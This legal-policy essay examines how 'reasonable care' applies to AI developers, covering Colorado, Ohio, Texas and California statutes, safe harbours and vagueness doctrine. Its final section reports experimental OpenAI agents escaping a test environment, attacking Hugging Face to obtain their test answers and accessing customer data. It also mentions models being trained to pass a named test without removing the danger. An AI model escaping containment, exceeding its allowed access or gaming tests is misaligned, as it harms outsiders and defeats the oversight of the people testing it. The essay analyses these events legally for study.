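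Under Section 16, a company's compliance with a statute, like compliance with a regulation, is evidence of care but not proof of it. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be negligent. The one firm exception is that nobody is negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids. If a privacy law required a developer to delete conversations after 30 days, a plaintiff could not argue that the developer should have kept them longer to look for signs of an attack.

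A large AI developer's own promises could set the standard of care in lawsuits against it under California's SB 53, which makes it unlawful for the developer to break its published safety framework. Courts normally treat a company's breach of its internal rules only as evidence of negligence. But under California's doctrine of negligence per se, violating a statute can create a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. For the doctrine to apply, the plaintiff would first have to persuade the court that SB 53 was designed to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. The developer would reply that the law's purpose was to inform the public. No court appears to have decided whether the doctrine applies to SB 53.

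### Colorado's presumption

Colorado made the most ambitious attempt to define reasonable care for AI in advance. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in outcome as well as treatment.

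A developer that met the Act's more specific duties would have had the benefit of a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. It had to:

- give its customers documents describing the system's training data, limitations, testing and safeguards against discrimination;
- provide the information they needed to assess the system's impact;
- publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks;
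- tell the Attorney General and its customers about a risk of discrimination within 90 days of discovering that the system had probably caused some, or of receiving a credible report that it had.

Suppose a developer sold a program for ranking job applicants, and the Attorney General suspected that it ranked older people lower. In an enforcement action, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful if the developer showed that it had supplied the documents, published the summary and made its reports on time. To rebut this, the Attorney General might have shown that the developer never compared results by age, although the comparison would have taken a week and age discrimination in hiring is a well-known risk. A developer that had published no summary would have lost the presumption and violated the Act, but the Attorney General would still have had to prove that it was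 careless about discrimination.

The presumption was weaker than it sounds, because under Colorado's general rule of evidence a presumption requires the other side to produce contrary evidence but does not shift the burden of proof. The Attorney General, as the party bringing the case, would have had that burden anyway. The presumption would have mattered most when the state had little evidence beyond an unequal outcome, and earlier, when the state was deciding whether to bring a case.

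The wording was also circular. Developers qualified for the presumption by complying with "this section", and the first duty in that section was to use reasonable care. Taken literally, this meant a developer had to prove it had used reasonable care before a court could presume that it had. A judge would probably have read "this section" to mean only the section's specific duties. The Attorney General could also make rules about what the presumption required, so the official who would have to rebut the presumption could have made it harder to qualify for.

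Businesses that used the systems ("deployers" in the Act) had a similar duty and a similar presumption. They generally had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and offer people an appeal against an unfavourable decision, with human review where feasible. The programme had to be "reasonable" in light of the business's size, its data, and either NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable standard. A business could therefore show that it had been reasonable only if somebody else judged its programme reasonable.

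The Act also gave an affirmative defence to a company that had found and corrected a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. The company had to prove this, and also prove that it complied with the latest versions of both the NIST framework and the ISO standard, or with an approved alternative. Certain insurers and banks already under comparable supervision had a full safe harbour, because the Act declared them "in full compliance".

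The presumption and the defence applied only when the Attorney General enforced the Act. A rejected applicant could not sue under the Act. She could still sue under other discrimination laws, and the developer could not have used either protection in that suit.

### Replaced before it began

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, Workforce Bulletin reported. In 2025 the Colorado General Assembly postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit followed, and a court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser also had no plans to enforce the Act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

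Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it by large majorities within two weeks. Polis signed it on 14 May. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes it as the result of several years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and companies worried about the cost. The old Act never took effect, so nobody tested its presumption in court.

The new law replaces the duty of care with more specific duties, listed in the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). From 1 January 2027, developers of automated decision-making systems must document the systems' intended uses, training data and limitations. A business must tell people when it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days, and the person can have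 incorrect data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". Until 2030, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before suing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the law.

A company can more easily tell whether it has sent an explanation within 30 days than whether it has taken reasonable care. But a business that promptly explains a biased decision has met its duty to explain, and the bias is left to older discrimination laws. In discrimination cases, the new law divides fault between developers and deployers. It also voids contract terms that make one party indemnify another for that other party's own discriminatory acts, according to Holland & Knight (2026). As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's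 *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) expressly barred companies from using compliance with it as a defence under other laws.

The replacement law still has at least one open-ended term, because it applies only when a system "materially influences" a decision. In October 2026 the Attorney General's department published draft rules that would presume, in some cases, that a system does so and that the law therefore covers the company. The earlier law's presumption was instead that a company had been careful. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption, while the privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules.

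Crenshaw also rightly objected to the department's promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The promise is not binding and the department has not defined those words, so a company cannot safely rely on it. An official's promise of restraint gives a company even less certainty than a weak presumption would.

### Ohio and Texas

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gave businesses a stronger and simpler bargain. A business has an affirmative defence to tort claims alleging that poor security led to a data breach if it has and follows a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the Center for Internet Security's controls. What the programme must include depends on the business's size, resources and data. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme.

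Two years earlier, California's Attorney General had treated a failure to adopt the same Center's controls as unreasonable. Ohio's statute, by contrast, is expressly not intended to create a minimum standard, so a business without a programme is no worse off than before. Other states offer different protections. Connecticut's 2021 law, for example, protects a business only from punitive damages.

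Under Ohio's defence, the parties can still dispute whether a programme "reasonably conforms". But that question is narrower than whether the business was careful, and experts can answer much of it by comparing the programme with a published document.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a general AI law enacted in 2025, took effect in January 2026. It mostly forbids intentional wrongs, such as developing a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. The statute presumes that everyone used reasonable care, without requiring any listed steps first. That presumption has little effect, because a company that deliberately built a system to discriminate could hardly defend itself by showing that it was careful.

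The law's defence is more useful. A company escapes liability if it discovered its own violation in one of several ways, including feedback, adversarial testing, or an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Following the framework is not enough unless the company also found the violation, although people sometimes describe the defence as a safe harbour for following NIST. Colorado's 2024 defence demanded more, because the company had to comply with a framework however it found the violation, and also had to correct it.

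The EU's AI Act presumes that a high-risk system meets its requirements if the system follows official "harmonised" technical standards. These standards give companies a much more detailed target than NIST's framework does, but they have to be written first, and the European standards bodies fell behind schedule. That was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk requirements.

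### Paying a private body to decide

Under California's SB 813, private experts rather than legislators would have decided which precautions were reasonable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version of the bill, which would have had the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the defendant could have used the certification as an affirmative defence to any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

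The protection from liability was very broad. In the committee's example, a company puts certified self-driving software into its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems, and a car kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee feared that businesses would avoid examining certified products, because not knowing about problems would protect them from an accusation of intent. It also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to compete for customers.

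The bill gave the Attorney General little control over the certifiers. The office had to approve at least one, could not change an applicant's plan, and would have relied on each organisation's audit of its own independence. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. Consumer lawyers and technology trade groups both opposed the bill. The trade groups wanted to use established standards bodies and objected that industry would have too small a role. The lawyers argued that courts could already consider good private standards, and that injured people should not lose their claims if the standards turned out to be poor.

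The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used due care. A plaintiff could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". This change would have greatly weakened the protection, because a plaintiff with a credible expert could probably have rebutted the presumption, and businesses that used the product would have lost their protection altogether. The Attorney General would also have had to make rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

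Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) says the laws establish a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The governor's office called these the nation's first standards for such audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes what each law does and mentions no protection from lawsuits, so that part of the original bargain seems to have been dropped. From 2029, only registered auditors can conduct the audits that AB 1405 covers. OpenAI supported both laws, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them.

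Even without a presumption, either side could use an assessment as evidence in a negligence case, much as it could use METR's reviews of Anthropic.

### The case for protecting developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the fullest argument for the original bargain. Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed that developers could choose oversight by a private body that would hold them to a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection was narrower than the one in the first version of SB 813, which also covered accidents without misuse. Under Ball's scheme, a developer could still be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

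Ball objects to leaving the first AI safety standards to judges and juries "with no particular expertise on the topic", who can set them only when an accident happens to reach trial. Most tort claims end in settlement or dismissal and produce no precedent. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if another company was more to blame. He adds that only about half of the money from tort awards reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He also argues that fear of liability caused a crisis in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day-care centres and many others struggled to get insurance.

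These are good reasons for clearer standards, and K.G.M.'s verdict illustrates the first well. They are weaker reasons for immunity, because a legislature could publish standards and still let injured people argue that a developer should have done more.

Ball argues for immunity mainly by analogy. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody holds a power company responsible for crimes committed with electricity. Intelligence has even more uses, so almost any misuse of an AI model would be foreseeable, and its developer might become responsible for everything people did with it. But a plaintiff must show both that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. A telephone company can seldom tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse some dangerous requests and monitor for others, as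 Anthropic acknowledged during the debate over SB 1047.

Other bills would protect developers without any certifier. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the federal RISE Act, which would shield developers from many claims over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using AI, if the developers published specified documentation. SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, covered the largest harms, including 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. A frontier developer would not be liable for such harms if it had published its safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. Neither bill appears to have become law.

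The Illinois proposal would have replaced reasonable care with a much lower standard for developers that published documents California and New York already require, without offering a lower standard in return. The law usually requires more care when the possible harm is greater. The proposal would have required less, so a developer that was merely careless might have had to compensate one injured person but not a thousand.

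### What companies do with a safe harbour

Clear legal protection can encourage companies to spend on safety, because they know which tests will count and their insurers can check whether they ran them. Specifying the steps in advance also reduces hindsight bias, since jurors can decide whether a company took them without estimating how likely the accident looked beforehand.

The danger is that the company will do no more than that. Suppose a further safeguard would cost $2 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm. A company that expects to pay for the harm will buy the safeguard. Under a full safe harbour, the company would not pay for the harm, so it would save $2 million by leaving the safeguard out. Under a presumption that injured people rebut half the time, it would expect to pay $2.5 million in damages without the safeguard, so it would still buy it. If they succeeded only a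 quarter of the time, expected damages would fall to $1.25 million and the company would not buy the safeguard.

Lists also go out of date. A list written in 2024 would probably have left out precautions against AI agents that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Colorado and Texas tried to avoid this problem by referring to the latest version of NIST's documents, but a new version helps only if NIST publishes it in time and makes it specific enough to apply.

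The capture of certifiers is a well-documented problem, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, many of whom reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. Their 2013 paper reported that these auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and that the factories reduced their pollution. California could copy much of this, although it would be difficult to find a second team able to check an audit of a frontier model.

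Much less evidence exists on whether safe harbours make companies more careful. Colorado's presumption never took effect, and nobody appears to have measured whether Ohio's defence improved security. Medicine provides some indirect evidence. In the 1990s Maine let doctors in four specialties defend themselves by showing that they had followed official guidelines, but they hardly ever used the defence. In 2014 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon and estimated that a similar safe harbour would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only about 1% of them.

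Doctors seem to change how they treat patients when the legal standard changes. Michael Frakes found in 2013 that when states began judging doctors by a national standard instead of local custom, the gap between state and national treatment rates shrank by 30% to 50%, but patients' health did not measurably change.

Copyright law shows how strongly companies can respond to a safe harbour with clear steps. Since 1998 a federal statute has protected online platforms from damages over their users' uploads if, among other things, they promptly remove material when a copyright owner complains. Platforms built large systems for handling complaints. But in a 2016 study of automated complaints, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found possible flaws in nearly a third. Platforms had a much stronger reason to remove the material than to check whether the complaint was right. Colorado's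 2024 list for developers consisted mainly of documents and reports, so developers would probably have produced many of them whether or not their systems became fairer.

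## Is the word too vague?

Companies want presumptions and safe harbours partly because they think "reasonable" is too vague to follow on its own. Some argue that the US Constitution forbids the government from punishing anyone under such a vague standard. Others accept that the standard is lawful but think it makes bad policy. The constitutional argument will probably fail against most AI safety laws, but the policy argument is harder to settle.

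### The constitutional test

The Constitution bars the federal government and the states from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. A law violates this guarantee if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or is so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Lawyers call such a law void for vagueness.

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected a shop's challenge to a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items marketed for use with illegal drugs. The Court explained that the test is looser for business rules because businesses can read the relevant laws before they act and can often ask an official what a law means. It also tolerates more imprecision in civil laws than in criminal ones, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe, but it is stricter with laws that might deter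 protected speech.

California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act relied mainly on civil penalties and applied to companies with plenty of lawyers, so a court would probably have used the looser test. Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned the leniency towards civil laws in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), pointing out that civil penalties can be harsher than criminal ones. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation, 10% of the cost of training compute, would have been at least $10 million for a model that cost more than $100 million to train. The Supreme Court has not adopted Gorsuch's view.

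### Turpentine and sugar

In *Nash v. United States* (1913), executives of a turpentine and rosin trader faced criminal charges under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court had recently read that law to forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade. The executives argued that nobody should go to prison for misjudging what a jury would find unreasonable.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that people's fates often depend on "estimating rightly, that is, as the jury subsequently estimates it, some matter of degree". Someone whose act causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous common experience shows the act to be. The Court upheld the law but reversed the convictions because of an error in the jury instructions.

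Eight years later, in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the Court struck down a law with similar wording. Congress had made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, and the government had prosecuted a St Louis grocery company over its price for sugar. The Court held that the law set no ascertainable standard of guilt. A reasonable price could have meant the grocer's cost plus a customary profit, the price before the war or whatever other shops charged, and judges applying the law had already reached conflicting results.

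Chief Justice Edward White distinguished cases such as *Nash* because the text or subject of those laws supplied some standard. For generations, judges had decided which restraints of trade were unreasonable, but they had no comparable tradition of judging sugar prices.

Holmes had drawn a more useful distinction in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914): people can judge from experience how dangerous an act is, but they cannot calculate prices in a market that does not exist. Kentucky's courts read its law as requiring companies to work out what their goods would have sold for in a normal, competitive market, which Holmes thought demanded "gifts that mankind does not possess".

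A duty of reasonable care looks safe from a vagueness challenge under these cases because negligence law has given the phrase content for well over a century. A developer's best reply is that estimating the danger of an unprecedented model is more like guessing an imaginary price than judging how fast to drive. But reasonable care does not require a correct estimate, only the investigation and precautions that a careful developer would have undertaken on the evidence available. New York's abandoned ban on "unreasonable risk" would have been more vulnerable to a challenge if courts had read it to mean the model's actual danger, regardless of what the developer could have known. A court could have avoided that problem by reading the ban to cover only risks that a careful developer would have recognised as unreasonable.

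### Real conduct and imagined crimes

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) gives the clearest recent guidance. Under a federal law, anyone who illegally possessed a gun and had three previous convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences faced at least 15 years in prison. Violent felonies included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply this clause, judges had to imagine an ordinary example of the earlier crime, estimate its risk and decide whether the risk was serious enough, without considering what the defendant had actually done. The Supreme Court struck down the clause.

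The government had warned that such a ruling would endanger dozens of laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk". Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed, because almost all of those laws concern how risky a defendant's actions were on a particular occasion. He wrote that the Court did not doubt that legislators may generally apply a qualitative standard to "real-world conduct", and quoted Holmes's remark from *Nash* in support.

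A ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk fits that description, because it concerns one company's release of one model, and a court can examine the model's test results and safeguards. If nobody has been hurt yet, the court still has to predict what users will do, but it does not have to imagine the conduct it is judging.

Scalia also rejected the idea that a law is valid as long as some conduct obviously breaks it. He noted that charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable, yet the law in *Cohen Grocery* was void. A state therefore could not save a hopelessly vague AI law just by pointing to a developer that had done no testing.

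Courts do occasionally reject "reasonable" as a legal standard. In the late 1990s Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit on many roads, and drivers had to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. A patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph but offered no opinion on what speed would have been lawful. In *State v. Stanko* (1998) the Montana Supreme Court held that the requirement was too vague. Courts elsewhere have generally upheld similar speed laws. The case was also criminal, and Montana could easily fix the problem by posting a numerical limit, whereas no legislature has an equivalent number for AI safety.

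A company's own records can help show that it had fair notice of what an open-ended duty required. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida in 2010, safety officials relied on that duty to order the company to keep trainers further from the whales during shows. SeaWorld argued that it had lacked fair notice, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), partly because the company had recorded earlier incidents of aggression and had already imposed similar restrictions for that whale. A developer that had seen a danger in its own tests and limited some uses of the model because of it would have the same difficulty arguing that it lacked notice.

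### Challenges to AI laws

The AI company xAI has challenged at least two state AI laws as too vague. It challenged the words "reasonable care" only in its Colorado case, and the legislature replaced the law before any court ruled on that claim.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, calls "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" in Colorado's 2024 AI Act "undefined and uncertain". It raises more specific doubts about other terms. The Act did not count some efforts to "redress historical discrimination" as discrimination, and xAI asks how far back in history a developer would have to look. It also asks whether a single consumer's complaint would be a "credible report" that a developer had to pass on to the Attorney General. These are better targets than "reasonable care", because courts have less experience with the terms.

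The complaint also objects that the Attorney General could both make rules under the Act and enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI says this left him alone to decide what broke the law. That overstates his power, since he would still have had to convince a court. Many agencies both write and enforce rules. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a chance to get an official clarification counts in a law's favour.

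The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but its own complaint relied on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). xAI, the department and Colorado's Attorney General then jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might change the law, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that his order protected companies from penalties for anything they did until two weeks after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continued.

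Less than three weeks later, Colorado repealed the duty of care that xAI had called vague. According to HR Dive (2026), the court's order called for xAI to seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of new legislation or rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the lawsuit was still pending in October.

The California case produced a ruling, but it concerns a disclosure law. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems, covering 12 listed topics. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his reasons. He accepted that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear on its own, but said the list of topics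 explained it. The list was not exhaustive, but he thought that was probably not a defect, because the appeals court above him had upheld standards that listed no factors. xAI also complained that the law did not define "dataset", and he noted that the company had used the word easily throughout its own complaint.

His reasoning would help a state defend a duty of reasonable care. SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging a developer's care, which would have served much the same purpose as AB 2013's topics. A developer whose own safety policy promises "reasonable" safeguards would also struggle to argue in court that it does not understand the word.

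The ruling was preliminary. Bernal found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on the existing record, and said later evidence might change his mind. He also held that xAI could sue before the state had acted against it, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). On 18 November xAI asked the appeals court to reverse his decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

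xAI relied on free speech in a third lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Free speech could also strengthen a vagueness claim, because if courts treat a model's output as its developer's protected speech, they might apply the stricter version of the vagueness test to a law that makes developers restrict what a model will write. A duty to protect a model from thieves would not raise this free speech issue.

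### When a standard is the cheaper choice

A law can be clear enough to be constitutional and still leave companies unsure what it requires. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards offers a way to decide whether that uncertainty is worth accepting. Legislators write a rule once, but people have to interpret a standard each time they plan something or go to court. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and similar each time, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

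Suppose a detailed rule on testing AI models would cost $10 million more to write than a standard, but would save developers $400,000 in legal and expert advice on each release. The savings would cover the extra cost after 25 releases, which would take two and a half years if the few companies covered made ten releases a year between them. If new capabilities made the rule obsolete after one year, the standard would be cheaper.

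On those figures, a standard suits frontier AI because few companies are involved and the technology changes quickly. But standards normally become clearer as courts apply them, and that may never happen in a field with few lawsuits. Confidential settlements and unexplained jury verdicts would make the problem worse. Some of a developer's tasks are also routine enough for rules. Protecting a model from theft involves many of the same steps at every company, and New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearer than a duty to report "promptly" would be.

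The possibility of irreparable harm complicates the comparison. If a court clarifies a standard only after a disaster, the next developer may learn from the ruling, but it comes too late to protect the victims. Companies also have too little reason to avoid harm they could never afford to pay for, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984. A developer worth $20 billion faces the same maximum loss from a $20 billion accident as from a $200 billion one.

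This is a good argument for checking precautions before a release, but officials can apply a standard at that stage too. SB 1047 would have had auditors check compliance with its duty of care every year, and British safety inspectors enforce "so far as is reasonably practicable" without waiting for an accident. Legislators can therefore keep the flexible wording and still have precautions checked early, provided somebody has the expertise to apply it.

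### The critics' case

In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair description of the ban on unreasonable risk, but it was at least as good a reason to clarify the ban as to remove it. The amendments removed it, though the legislature could have directed the Department of Financial Services to use its new rulemaking power to define an unreasonable risk.

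Other critics feared open-ended liability. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models, even though nobody could predict every use. She expected developers to pull back and act defensively. Li overstated the bill's demands, since a duty of reasonable care does not require anyone to foresee everything, but her prediction of how developers would react is more plausible.

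The law professor Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee showed in the 1980s how an uncertain standard can make a company too careful. Suppose a developer faces $10 million in expected harm and sees a 30% chance that a jury would find its precautions inadequate. Its expected liability is $3 million. Another round of tests would cost $1 million and prevent only $200,000 of harm, so the tests are not worth their cost. But if they would also cut the chance of losing in court to 10%, the developer's expected liability would fall by about $2 million, to $980,000, and it would save money by running them.

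Uncertainty can also make a company too careless. Suppose the tests cost $1 million and would prevent $1.5 million of harm, but would cut the company's chance of losing in court only from 30% to 25%. Its expected liability would fall from $3 million to about $2.1 million. That saving is less than the cost of the tests, so the company would skip them. Critics who say vague duties make developers too cautious are therefore describing only one possible effect.

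Neither SB 1047's duty of care nor New York's ban took effect, so the evidence on how companies react comes from other fields. In 1996, the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan reported that limits on malpractice liability cut spending on treatment for elderly Americans with serious heart disease by 5% to 9% without noticeably worse results. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had led to some wasteful care, although later studies have generally found smaller effects or none. The 1996 study also concerns how much doctors had to fear from a lawsuit, not how vague their duty was.

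Vagueness hurts small companies most because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of legal advice. SB 1047 would have directly affected few of them because its cost thresholds were high, including $10 million for fine-tuning an existing model. Critics replied that start-ups would still suffer if large developers stopped sharing models for others to build on. That concern was reasonable, but it depended on how a handful of companies would respond, and it was never tested because the bill didn't become law.

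The best evidence on small firms may come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires "appropriate" security measures and took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists found that about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared afterwards, and that the number of new ones fell by half. But the regulation also brought paperwork, new rights for users and large fines, so the study cannot separate the effect of vague wording from the effects of these other changes.

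### The defenders' case

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the bill demanded nothing unfamiliar because developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under tort law. That claim about the law is well founded, and it exposes a weakness in the critics' position, since removing "reasonable" from a statute does not remove the tort duty. A company that fully complies with California's SB 53 can still face a jury that has to decide whether it took reasonable care.

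But the supporters' argument does not cover the penalties and court orders that the state could have sought under SB 1047, sometimes before anyone was hurt. A company might reasonably accept a vague duty when only compensation is at stake but want more precision when the state can block a product.

Defenders also say that fixed rules become outdated, as password requirements did. In the early 2000s NIST advised organisations to make people use special characters in their passwords and change them regularly, and many employers made this compulsory. People responded with predictable variations, such as adding an exclamation mark or raising a number by one, and in 2017 NIST advised against both requirements. A company under a duty of reasonable care could have dropped them earlier if it had evidence that they did not work, while a company under a law that required them would have had to wait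 for an amendment.

Companies can game fixed rules as well. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A law that required an AI model to pass one named test for dangerous capabilities would tempt a developer to train the model to pass that test without removing the danger. The Volkswagen case doesn't show that companies behave better under vague rules, however. A developer can also game a reasonableness standard by hiring experts who will call almost anything reasonable.

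Officials can apply a broad standard more consistently than precise rules, although critics usually assume the opposite. John and Valerie Braithwaite compared the two approaches in a study of nursing homes published in 1995. American inspectors worked from more than 500 specific federal standards, while Australian inspectors used 31 broad ones, such as whether a home gave its residents a homelike environment. The Australian ratings were more consistent from one inspector to another. The Americans had too many rules to check them all, so different inspectors noticed different violations.

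The study is some of the best evidence for the defenders, but it was about trained inspectors who visited many homes and could discuss their ratings with colleagues. A specialist AI agency might apply a broad standard about as consistently. Juries, which meet once and usually give no reasons, would find that much harder.

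## How would the test apply to a frontier AI developer?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents left a research environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of its own experimental models, and no customer had misused a product. The incident therefore raises the question of what care a developer owes outsiders before it releases anything.

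Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to get the answers to their cybersecurity test. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models or data. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, though it may have meant only its own customers' data. It also said it was isolating its tests more strictly, limiting internet access and adding monitoring.

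### California's complaint

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

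Bonta wants court orders that change how OpenAI works, and he relies on two laws that let the state ask for them. He did not plead negligence, which compensates people for their injuries, although these sound like allegations of negligence.

The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Here Bonta mainly targets OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. Courts have used several tests for "unfair". Under one, a judge weighs the harm to victims against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct, much as in the Hand formula. Another uses the Federal Trade Commission's three conditions. Under a third, a practice is unfair if it offends a policy that the legislature has stated in a specific law.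 The passage about "due care" in the findings of SB 53 might count as such a policy.

The second law concerns public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share, typically by blocking a road or polluting a river. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court required the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. An interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social value of the conduct that caused it. So California does not have to prove that OpenAI breached its duty of care, but a judge can hardly weigh harm against social value without considering which precautions OpenAI could have taken and what they would have cost.

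The nuisance claim is the bolder of the two. An attack on one company's servers is not obviously an injury to the public, so Bonta stresses the continuing danger to anything connected to the internet. He can cite a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to remove hazards from old houses, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing that it was dangerous. But that paint was already on people's walls, whereas the danger from OpenAI lies mostly in tests it may run in future. The company can also argue that its new safeguards have reduced that danger.

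Bonta is also asking for restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They would be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement about safety, as California courts have sometimes done. A judge will probably decide all of this, because there is no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law.

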